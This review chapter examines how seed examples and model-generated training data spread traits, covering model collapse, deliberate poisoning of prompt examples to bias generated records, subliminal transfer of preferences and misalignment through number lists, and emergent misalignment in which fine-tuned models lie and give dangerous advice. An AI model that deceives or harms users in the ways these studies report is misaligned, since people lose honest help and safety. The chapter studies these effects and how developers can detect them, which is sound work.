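In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated training makes traits grow. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The seven traits included sycophancy, misanthropy, a mystical tone they call "bliss" and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky".

For each trait, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of model-written seed examples. The model then answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers. They repeated this for several cycles without a filter. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test questions. A run counted as amplification if its score in any cycle from the fourth onward was at least 15 points above that of the model trained on the seeds.

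Traits mostly held steady or decayed. With 250 or 1,000 new answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 cycles. This fits the clock example, where a model trained on more answers copies its predecessor more closely. But larger sets probably also meant more training steps, which could explain part of the difference.

The exceptions often disappeared when the experiment was changed slightly or repeated. With 24 seeds and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, the lucky trait grew until the responses were almost entirely emojis. With 26 seeds, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues also repeated cases of growth with new random numbers but the same seed-trained model. The growth returned in none of ten attempts for the lucky trait and in five of ten for sycophancy. When they retrained the seed model as well, it never returned. A developer who saw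 only the original run for the lucky trait might have blamed the seeds for growth that was mostly due to chance.

The researchers ran a similar test with free-form documents instead of answers, on four models with up to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, even though a single high score in a late cycle was enough to count. In some of these cases, the amplification persisted when the researchers changed the training settings.

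With preference training, by contrast, the lucky and bliss traits increased under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. Because every pair rewarded a difference from the initial model, every cycle pushed in the same direction, as repeated filtering for the same style does.

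When the researchers restarted from the initial model in each cycle, the growth mostly disappeared. The only exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Growth under DPO also made sentences much shorter, although the model remained fairly coherent. Growth under ordinary fine-tuning damaged coherence more.

These experiments used small datasets, single questions and two families of models, and the scores came from a weak judge. The DPO setup also assumed that users always prefer the newest model, which is an unusually consistent preference. The results are good evidence that growth is not automatic, but they don't show how often it occurs in commercial training.

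Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured a slower decline. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that expressed a liking for owls, then ran three chains of ten generations, restarting from the same base each time. The share of answers that mentioned an owl fell from 100% to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The untreated model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would reach zero. The later models trained only on number sequences from their predecessors, so a preference expressed in ordinary text might last longer.

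*Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) also reports growth without preference training: GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became steadily more right-leaning over repeated rounds, even with measures that limited other kinds of deterioration. Stable writing quality therefore does not guarantee that a model's opinions will stay stable. If the lean came from GPT-2 itself, the result would fit the idea that repeated rounds bring out a model's own tendencies.

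### Model collapse

Repeated rounds can also cause model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models progressively deteriorate. Rare content disappears first, and the output becomes narrower.

Much of this can happen by chance. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a simple model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* to predict each word from the two before it. Le then trained 12 further generations, each on text generated by the previous one. The last training text contained a fifth as many of the book's rarer words as the first, and a sample from the last model reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." A calculation that drew words at random in proportion to their previous frequency predicted the loss of rare words almost exactly. No filter removed the rare words, and the model had no particular bias against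 them. A feature found in only one or two seeds could disappear in the same way.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tests more directly whether different starting data lead to the same result. The researchers used two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and two starting sets of 50,000 passages. One set came from the Pile, a large public text collection, and the other from an artificial grammar with no irregular forms. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them. They ran each condition five times.

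Their main measure is systematicity, or how closely similarity in meaning goes with similarity in grammatical form. It is 0.43 for human text. Without a filter, LLaMA-2 gave these results:

| Starting text | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural passages | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular passages | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The gap between the two starting sets shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. Guo, Wu and Yiu see this as consistent with convergence to the model's prior, as iterated learning predicts. The result is suggestive, but two chains can also converge because both deteriorate. The chains could also agree on this measure and still differ in subject matter or opinions. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved that fine-tuning works like Bayesian learning.

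The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original diversity after ten generations, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared early, while simple sentences survived. Irregular verb forms in English fell by 43%, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation. If seeds behave similarly, their most unusual features would disappear first, and those may be the features a developer hired a specialist to provide.

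### Human data in every round

New human data can stop the loss, because it restores what the previous round dropped. Le replaced part of each generation's training text with fresh text from the original source. Le did this for the simple model and, using a different text, for OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model. The table shows the share of rare words that remained in the training text at the end. Its last column extends the earlier example of answers that include a check. It assumes that 5% of the human answers also include one and that the filter applies only to generated answers.

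| Human data in each round | Simple model, 12 generations | OPT-125m, 10 generations | Eventual share of answers with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% | 100% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% | 45% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% | 17% |

Human data therefore slows both a takeover and the loss of rare material, but a small amount does little against a strong filter. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with real data in every round, the favoured items still gain, but the output stays within a limited distance of the best model of the real data.

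Mixing in human data pulls the output towards whatever that data contains, so it does not necessarily preserve the influence of the seeds. If the new data is ordinary web text, the teacher's habits may fade sooner. If the developer adds the original seeds again, as *Self-Instruct* does in its prompts, their influence continues. Developers can also keep all past data, which preserved all the rare words in Le's simple model.

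### Restarts and inherited weights

A developer can start each round from the base model or continue from the latest weights. With a restart, the seeds can influence the new model only through the generated data. Continuing from the latest weights also lets the seeds influence it through what earlier rounds trained into those weights.

Le compared models that inherited weights from the previous round with models that restarted each round. He invented 2,000 people, assigned each to a city, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. With 30% fresh data in each round, the inherited models gave the right city for 65% of the people, compared with 19% for the restarted models. When 40% of the people moved between rounds, the inherited models were still more accurate, at 28% against 12%. But inherited weights also preserve outdated seeds, and these models named a former city for 21%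 of the people, compared with 8% for the restarted models.

In another experiment, on recent research abstracts, models with inherited weights became worse at predicting rare words than restarted models did. Each restart recovers the base model's broad vocabulary, which inherited weights gradually lose. Continuing from the latest weights may therefore preserve what the model learned from the seeds but lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

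*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses "seeded" to mean that each student starts from the previous student's weights, rather than from a seed dataset. A copy of the student practises a task such as translation, and the student then imitates that copy for a limited number of steps. This raised task scores while limiting the drift away from normal language. The result shows that inheriting weights need not lead to runaway change, at least when imitation alternates with practice.

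### The strictness of the filter

In the selection formula, only the ratio between keep rates affects the shares. Keeping 6% and 3% gives the same shares as keeping 60% and 30%, but at the lower rates fewer examples survive and chance losses are more likely. If the filter kept 60% of answers with the check and 50% of those without it, the share with the check would grow from 5% to only 12% after five rounds. If it kept 60% and 15%, that share would reach 98%. When a person picks one of K candidates, no item's probability can grow more than K-fold in a round, so Ferbach and colleagues describe small values of K as a brake.

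Guo, Wu and Yiu found that keeping a random 70% of the passages left systematicity at 0.33 after ten generations, about the same as with no filter. When they instead kept the 70% that scored best on a larger model's test of whether a passage communicated its content clearly, systematicity was 0.48, above its starting value of 0.41. They tried the second filter only on natural passages, so it is unclear whether it would also have preserved a difference between the two starting sets.

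A filter's criterion can matter more than how much it removes. In Le's experiments with OPT-125m, keeping a random half of the output preserved 57% of the rare words, while keeping the half to which the model itself assigned the highest probability preserved only 5%. Such a filter also removes anything unusual that the seeds contributed, though it might look like quality control because improbable text is often bad.

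### Pipelines in which the seeds still matter

Many of the pipelines described so far run for only one or two rounds, so the seeds' influence has little time to fade. A document such as Claude's constitution can keep its influence for as long as developers put it into the prompts, because that influence does not have to be passed on through the generated text.

Seeds probably matter least in long, unfiltered chains that restart from the base model, where the choice of base model and the amount of data per round may deserve more attention. Even there, seeds could still matter for a few generations, particularly if each round has enough data to copy them faithfully.

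When each round keeps only correct answers, the seeds matter mainly because they supply useful methods. A rare method can spread if it often leads to the right answer, as backtracking did in the priming experiments by Gandhi and colleagues. A method is therefore worth including in the seeds even if only a few examples show it, provided that each round is large enough for some outputs using it to pass the filter. Features that the filter does not test, such as tone, may keep the proportions they had in the seeds or drift towards what the base model usually produces.

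Seeds need the most careful review when preference training continues from the same weights, because even a slight tendency in the seeds can grow if people or models consistently prefer it. Flattery is an obvious candidate. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of consecutive cycles and monitoring undesirable traits that are likely to receive high ratings. Checking the seeds once at the start would not be enough, because a tendency too weak to notice in the first round could be obvious by the fifth.

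## Unintended traits that spread through generated data

Whether anyone notices an unwanted trait in time depends partly on where it appears. Some traits are visible in the seeds. Others show up only in counts across the whole generated set, because each example looks acceptable alone. In experiments since 2025, models have picked up preferences from lists of numbers that contain no readable trace of those preferences. Related research has found that training a model on a few thousand bad examples about one narrow subject can change how it behaves on many others.

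### Skewed examples in a prompt

Organisations with too few records to train a classifier can show some to a language model and have it generate more. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, tested what happens when those examples are skewed. They put up to 80 seed records in a prompt and had each of four open models generate 5,000 more.

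When the researchers raised the share of Black people among the examples, the share in the generated census records rose roughly in proportion. The generated share matched the prompt more closely with 80 examples than with 20. They then asked for equal numbers of men and women and changed only how many of the women in the examples had high incomes. The share of high earners among the generated women changed accordingly, while the share among the men stayed close to the even split in the prompt. With Mistral-7B, the men's incomes also shifted somewhat, but the larger models mostly confined the change to the women, so a better generator may copy a skew more precisely. Similarly, with Honovich and colleagues' weakest seed set, the generator left the constraints field empty about as often as its examples did.

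The researchers also simulated a contributor who deliberately supplies some of the 80 examples in order to link one group with one outcome. One test used COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years. The altered examples described African-American people who had reoffended. The researchers measured the gap

P(reoffends | African-American) − P(reoffends | everyone else),

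first in the generated records and then in the predictions that a classifier trained on those records made about real people. The table gives the gap in percentage points with 0%, 30% and 60% of the examples altered. F1 is a measure of the classifier's accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Gap in generated records | Gap in classifier's predictions | F1 on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
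| Granite-8B | 13, 25, 33 | 12, 32, 29 | 0.59, 0.56, 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 19, 38, 43 | 5, 27, 35 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14, 25, 41 | 23, 27, 43 | 0.54, 0.53, 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 51, 72, 85 | 34, 43, 57 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 |

A classifier trained on real records had a gap of 13 points. F1 hardly moved, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed the change. Records generated by Qwen-70B had a large gap even with no altered examples, so that gap must come mostly from the model or from how it processes the prompt.

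In a separate comparison of four classifiers, the gap with records from Granite-8B grew for three of them but fell from 52 to 41 points for a random forest, whereas the table shows an increase from 12 to 29 for the same type of classifier. The effect on the generated records is therefore better established than the effect on what a classifier learns from them.

In the main experiments, the researchers prompted the models to mirror the patterns in the examples, which might have explained the result. They therefore dropped that instruction and asked two of the models only for realistic records. The gaps still grew substantially in both the records and the predictions, while F1 stayed stable.

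Counting outcomes by group among the 80 examples would catch the clearest cases, but small samples vary a lot. When Recasens and colleagues drew many unaltered sets of 80 from the COMPAS records, 95% of them had a gap between −11 and 35 points. The altered sets had gaps of about 40 and 36 points, just outside that range. An unaltered sample that has a large gap by chance could presumably skew the generated records too, so a reviewer needs reliable outside figures to check the sample against.

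The reviewer also has to count the right combinations of traits. In another test, the examples gave high incomes more often to Black women and white men, and less often to white women and Black men. Granite-8B reproduced this pattern, which counts by race alone or sex alone would not have revealed.

A smaller gap can also make generated records less realistic. Older people are more likely to have diabetes, but altered examples of young people with the disease reduced the age gap in Granite-8B's records from 21 points to almost nothing.

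Repairing the examples helped only partly. The best method tested removed examples one at a time until the groups had nearly equal outcomes. When 30% of the COMPAS examples had been altered, it cut the gap in predictions from 32 to 12 points for Granite-8B, but only from 43 to 36 for Qwen-70B. On the census records, it nearly closed Qwen-70B's gap in predicted high incomes, but the gap in how often the classifier correctly identified people with high incomes rose from 9 to 36 points.

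### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and could even be charming, but the creatures turned up so often that they became a problem.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

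Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

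OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins increased with that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop that can spread such a habit. Playful answers earn more reward, and some of them contain goblins, so goblins become more common in the rollouts. Developers then reuse rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to repeat the habit. In the selection formula for repeated rounds, the reward acts as a filter that keeps goblins more often than other metaphors.

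A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs, however, were legitimate. OpenAI does not report how much of the spread came from reused text and how much from reinforcement learning, so the strength of the feedback loop is unclear.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions of creatures dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's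 prompt to suppress it.

The goblins came from a reward signal, so more careful seed writing would not have prevented them. They still matter for seeds because many recent seed sets, including the cold-start data of SciReasoner and Shopee, consist of answers from models trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who uses such answers may also pick up habits produced by a reward that nobody outside the original company has seen, and those habits can persist after the reward is removed.

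Reading a sample would probably not reveal a habit like this. OpenAI does not publish absolute rates, but suppose one answer in 1,000 originally mentioned a goblin. After a 175% increase, a reviewer who reads 200 answers has a 58% chance of seeing none, and one who sees a single goblin has little reason to object. A program that counts words in 100,000 answers would find about 275 mentions where it used to find 100. It can count every word in the vocabulary, so nobody needs to suspect goblins first. Separate counts for each system prompt would also have pointed to the Nerdy personality early on.

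### Gender in generated biographies

Word counts would miss some flaws that appear only across many examples. A single generated biography of a female nurse or a male professor is unremarkable. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether repeated training on such biographies strengthens the link between gender and occupation.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, each continuing the first 30 tokens of a human-written one, and the researchers trained it further on these. They repeated this for five rounds. In each round, they measured the gender gap in how often the model recognised a person's profession and combined the gaps for all professions into one score.

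The score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, peaking at 20.4 in the fourth round. General ability declined over the same rounds, with MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, falling from 42.1 to 32.1. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but this means little because the researchers measured it on each round's training data, and a model can easily predict its own writing.

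The first round is better evidence for an early warning, because the gap score rose to 15.8 while MMLU barely changed. When the researchers restarted from the same weights in each round, the score jumped to 17.5 in the first round, dipped to 14.2 in a later one, and was 17.9 after the fifth. In a third version, the model saw three whole biographies in its prompt and kept its weights between rounds. The score rose to 18.8, then fell to 13.5 as the model became worse at the task overall. The gap doesn't grow steadily in every set-up, and the large swings suggest that the scores are quite noisy.

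Proskurina and colleagues found the flaw by comparing error rates for men and women within each profession. A developer can easily make this comparison after each round, but it requires a test set that records gender and covers only the groups that someone has thought to compare.

### Preferences carried by numbers

The most puzzling case is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the method and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

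The experimenters give a teacher model a trait by fine-tuning it or by telling it, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, discard answers that contain anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal. A control student is trained on numbers from a model without the trait. The original study also used code and written reasoning as training data, and its students acquired misalignment (harmful or deceptive tendencies) as well as animal preferences. Vo and colleagues report that in the study's number experiments, the filter removed 23% to 38% of the teacher's output and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

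Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in open models but found it varied greatly. In the largest change they mention, a Qwen2.5-7B student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher told to favour him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. The effect was weaker with chess moves than with numbers, and another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

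Whether a trait spreads also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called rank determines the size of the addition. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about a favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but in only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights.

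It also largely disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. At rank 32, removing Qwen's default prompt from the test lowered the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit a trait. This makes accidental transmission less worrying, but it also means that a tester who uses a different system prompt could miss the trait in an affected model.

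Vo and colleagues' ten-generation owl experiment shows this problem more clearly. The last students still mentioned owls under the default system prompt, but did so in none of 180 answers without it. Even without the prompt, each student's internal activations had moved in the direction of the owl-loving teachers on every question.

### The shared base model

In the original experiments, transmission required a teacher and student that shared a base model or behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain why. In simplified form, suppose that fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d from the base. On an input x, its outputs then differ from the base model's by about J(x)d, where J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards the teacher's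 outputs moves its own weights by

s = η Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) d,

where η sets the size of the step and the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying the two movements together gives

d · s = η Σ |J(x) d|²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, imitation never pushes the student's weights away from the teacher's direction, and it usually pulls them towards it. A student with a different base has a different J(x), so the guarantee no longer applies. The argument covers one small step and a teacher whose weights have changed. It is only a partial explanation for experiments in which the teacher merely received a prompt.

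Later tests with numbers support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports training OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, and Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, for each of three favourite animals. None of the six combinations clearly increased how often the student named the teacher's favourite. When the OLMo teacher favoured cats, for example, the Qwen student named them in 1.2% of answers after training, compared with 2.0% before.

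*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It reports that social biases pass through harmless-looking text in several model families. The researchers deliberately biased a teacher model, had it write stories and code, and removed any text that referred to the group targeted by the bias. They then tested the student models on questions that didn't give enough information to answer, such as who probably committed a crime. The correct answer is "unknown", and a model's bias score rises when it picks the stereotype instead. After training on stories, the average score rose by 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. These figures use the highest score reached during training, so they overstate the effect.

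In those main results, however, each student learned from a teacher in its own family. The comparison between families is much less striking:

| Student | Stories from its own family | Stories from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +19.3 | +6.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +13.5 | −2.7 |

Cho and colleagues also report a rise of 23.17 points on questions about Muslims when Mistral-7B was trained on data generated by a model from another family. They give the same figure for the much larger Qwen3-32B, so one of the two may be a copying error. The study shows that the effect occurs within several model families and may partly cross between them.

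Stories could plausibly carry a bias between model families more easily than numbers do. They can express an attitude without naming a group, so part of the effect may be ordinary learning from content. Vo and colleagues also cite a suggestion that models from different families represent natural language more similarly than number sequences. Mathematics transmitted almost no bias, with scores rising by at most 2.5 points. When an unaltered teacher wrote the stories, the students' bias scores fell slightly, which suggests that ordinary generators don't usually cause this problem.

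A trait can even pass to a student that never sees the other model's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented words or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal then scored. In 17 of the 46 valid versions of the experiment, the student's preference shifted reliably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, typically making one animal's name about 7% more likely relative to another's, which was too little to change the student's answers. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from a different model family.

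### Checks for traits that nobody can read

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so careful human review would presumably have failed as well. Cho and colleagues had more success with a test that starts from a suspicion. For each example they calculated

w = log p(answer | prompt, suspected belief) − log p(answer | prompt),

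which shows how much more likely the answer becomes when the model is told to hold the belief. They compared the average with the averages for 20 neutral sentences of the same form, and flagged a dataset if it was more than three standard deviations higher. This caught 15 of 24 biased datasets and raised no false alarms on 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious bias but only one of the six with the gender bias.

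The test works only if someone guesses the right belief, and the student may not acquire the same trait as the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 favourite colours in which students often became more inclined towards colours related to the teacher's favourite. Developers can check more broadly by training a second student on data from an unmodified generator, as the experimenters did for their control, and asking both students the same wide range of questions under several system prompts.

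It also helps to know which model generated the data and whether the student shares its base model. Kutasov and colleagues took a sensible precaution by not using Claude Opus 4 as their generator. Using a generator from another model family should reduce the risk further, at least for number-like data.

### Narrow training sets with broad effects

Flaws that a reader can see in the data can also have effects that no reader would predict. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

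A control model trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, so the apparent deception seemed to matter more than the code itself.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 5,400 code examples and a wider set of tests. They note that the first study's best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, came from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a matching model trained on secure code, since any narrow fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's good behaviour.

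GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open models, three became misaligned in one of two runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did in both. Those two each have more than 200 billion parameters, so tests on small models may miss the problem.

The broader misalignment also appeared later than the insecure coding habit. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the habit but showed no detectable change on other subjects. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided the broader misalignment by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Testing saved copies of the model during training would therefore catch many cases. Stopping early only limits the damage, though, because the model still writes insecure code.

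Other mixtures can hide the problem from ordinary tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when they said a road trip.

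They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code looked almost perfectly aligned in standard tests, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Training on 10,000 more examples of good conversation did not fully remove the effect. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on it, but only when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, so the control supports a weaker claim than it first appeared to.

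A small share of bad examples in a seed set may affect the model's behavior only on the subject of those examples, so a developer who suspects some of the seed examples should write test questions that resemble them in topic and format. The bad examples in these experiments could at least be recognized by reading them. A security specialist could have spotted the insecure code before training, and a cook could have spotted the poison.

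No single specialist could cover all the subjects, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collects 49 fine-tuning datasets from this research. Earlier studies reported that 41 of them cause emergent misalignment. The datasets span 19 subjects, including medical, legal and financial advice, sports and aesthetic preferences.

Developers can also compare a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning to work out what the training data was about, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data made the traces in the activations fainter but did not erase them or eliminate the misalignment.

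These results also limit what developers can conclude from the cold-start experiments in which wrong answers did no lasting harm. Gandhi et al. and Misra et al. tested whether their models could solve puzzles and sums after reinforcement learning, but not how the models behaved towards people, so they could have missed a change of the kind that Betley et al. found.

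## How seed examples are reviewed

Most seed sets are small enough for someone to read in full. Reading catches wrong answers, missing reasoning and needless repetition, though it won't reveal every trait that a dataset can pass on. But interviews with people who work with generated data suggest that most look at a few examples and rely on intuition. Developers publish little about how they review seeds. For example, DeepSeek reports that people checked all of its rewritten cold-start traces, but doesn't say what instructions they followed.

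The fullest public procedure comes from InstructLab, the IBM and Red Hat project that collected seeds from volunteers until September 2025.

### The file a contributor wrote

Red Hat (2024) presented InstructLab as a way to regularly build new versions of a language model from community contributions. Contributors added seed examples to a taxonomy, a tree of folders arranged by subject and skill. A generator then used the seeds in a folder to write many more examples.

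Each contribution was a text file called qna.yaml, short for "question and answer". The teacher in the journey example might have written this one:

```yaml
version: 3
created_by: journey_teacher
task_description: To teach a language model to work out arrival times.
seed_examples:
  - question: A train leaves at 09:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?
    answer: Two hours after 09:40 is 11:40. Another 35 minutes makes it 12:15.
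  # at least four more examples
```

In InstructLab, a skill file shows the model how to do something. The project required at least five examples per skill, up from three before March 2024. Contributors also had to attach a short attribution file naming the source of the material, its creators and its licence.

A knowledge file, which teaches facts from a document, needed more material. Red Hat's *Creating skills and knowledge YAML files*, a guide to the company's commercial version of the system, requires five passages copied from the document, with three questions and answers on each, for a total of at least 15 pairs. The file also records the document's address and a commit hash, a code that identifies its exact version. A reviewer can therefore check every answer against the text the contributor used, even if someone later edits the document.

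The file's location mattered too, because the folder names went into the generator's prompt. A good example in the wrong folder could have misled the generator.

### From triage to the next model

A contributor submitted the file as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it is added to a shared project. The submission form had space for the model's answers before and after training on the new examples, and a box to confirm that the generator ran on the file without errors. Programs then checked the file's format and looked for personal information, abusive language and sexual content.

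Triagers, the first group of human reviewers, came next. *Triaging contributions*, InstructLab's guide for them, starts with factual questions, such as whether the file has enough examples and whether it contains private or hateful material. The later questions require judgement, such as whether the examples could improve the model and whether a language model can learn what they teach at all.

A triager could approve the submission, reject it, ask for changes or consult the rest of the team. Both approvals and rejections then went to a second group, the approvers, who had the final say. Triagers could not merge a skill into the taxonomy, and they had to refer anything related to safety to the approvers.

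According to InstructLab's *Docs*, a submission that passed the manual check went on to a trial run, in which the generator tried to write new examples from the seeds. The contributor had to fix the file if this failed; otherwise, the seeds went into the next model update. For knowledge files, InstructLab told contributors to expect each round of review to take days and retraining to take weeks. After retraining, a triager checked the new model's results before the project merged or closed the submission.

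The trial was probably less demanding than it sounds. *Triaging contributions* counts the trial as a success if the generator writes more instructions to a file. It mentions checking whether those instructions make sense for the skill only in a list of things to automate later, though some reviewers may well have read the output anyway.

### Grounds for rejection

The guide gives triagers these reasons to reject a skill:

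- A language model obviously wrote the answers.
- The triager could not confirm that the model lacked the skill.
- The examples were too repetitive, or some did not show the skill.
- An answer gave only the result when the question needed several steps of reasoning.
- The contributor sent successive turns of one chat instead of independent examples.
- The file had no model answers, or it contained knowledge and not a skill.

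Several of these fit the experiments on cold starts. Llama gained almost nothing from examples with empty reasoning, and a cold start seems to help most when it supplies something the base model lacks. Asking for the model's current answers is a simple way to find out what it lacks, and other developers could easily do the same.

InstructLab's rule against model-written text is less relevant now that many developers deliberately have models write their seeds. Triagers who didn't know the style were supposed to try ChatGPT or Bard until they could recognise it, which would catch only careless contributors. The rule may have been partly a legal precaution, since InstructLab also required original material and prohibited content from other systems.

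InstructLab received many jokes and poems in its early days but stopped accepting them because reviewers could not agree on which were good and feared that they were unconsciously biasing the model. It also rejected mathematics, which it was not trying to improve at the time, and code, which it left to specialised models. A triager might have rejected the teacher's file about trains as mathematics, although InstructLab did accept word problems.

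Wrong answers are not on the list. A triager who noticed one would presumably have asked for a correction, but the guide has no instruction to work through each answer.

### Mistakes in the official examples

One taxonomy file, which credits IBM as its creator, shows why someone should check seed examples. It teaches reasoning with tables, and all three of its examples contain errors. The first asks for the next temperature in a series, and its working uses the change between day 4 and day 5, although day 5 is the unknown value. The second asks which product sold best in each region. The answer given for the North is Product A, although the question includes the fact that Product B did best there. In the third, three people buy 10 pieces of fruit on the first day, 19 on the second and 17 on the third. The answer given for the day they bought the fewest is the third, when it should be the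 first.

Reasoning was one of the areas closed to volunteers, so these examples may never have gone through triage. The cold-start experiments showed that wrong answers do not always harm a model, but the ones here seem to have been unintentional.

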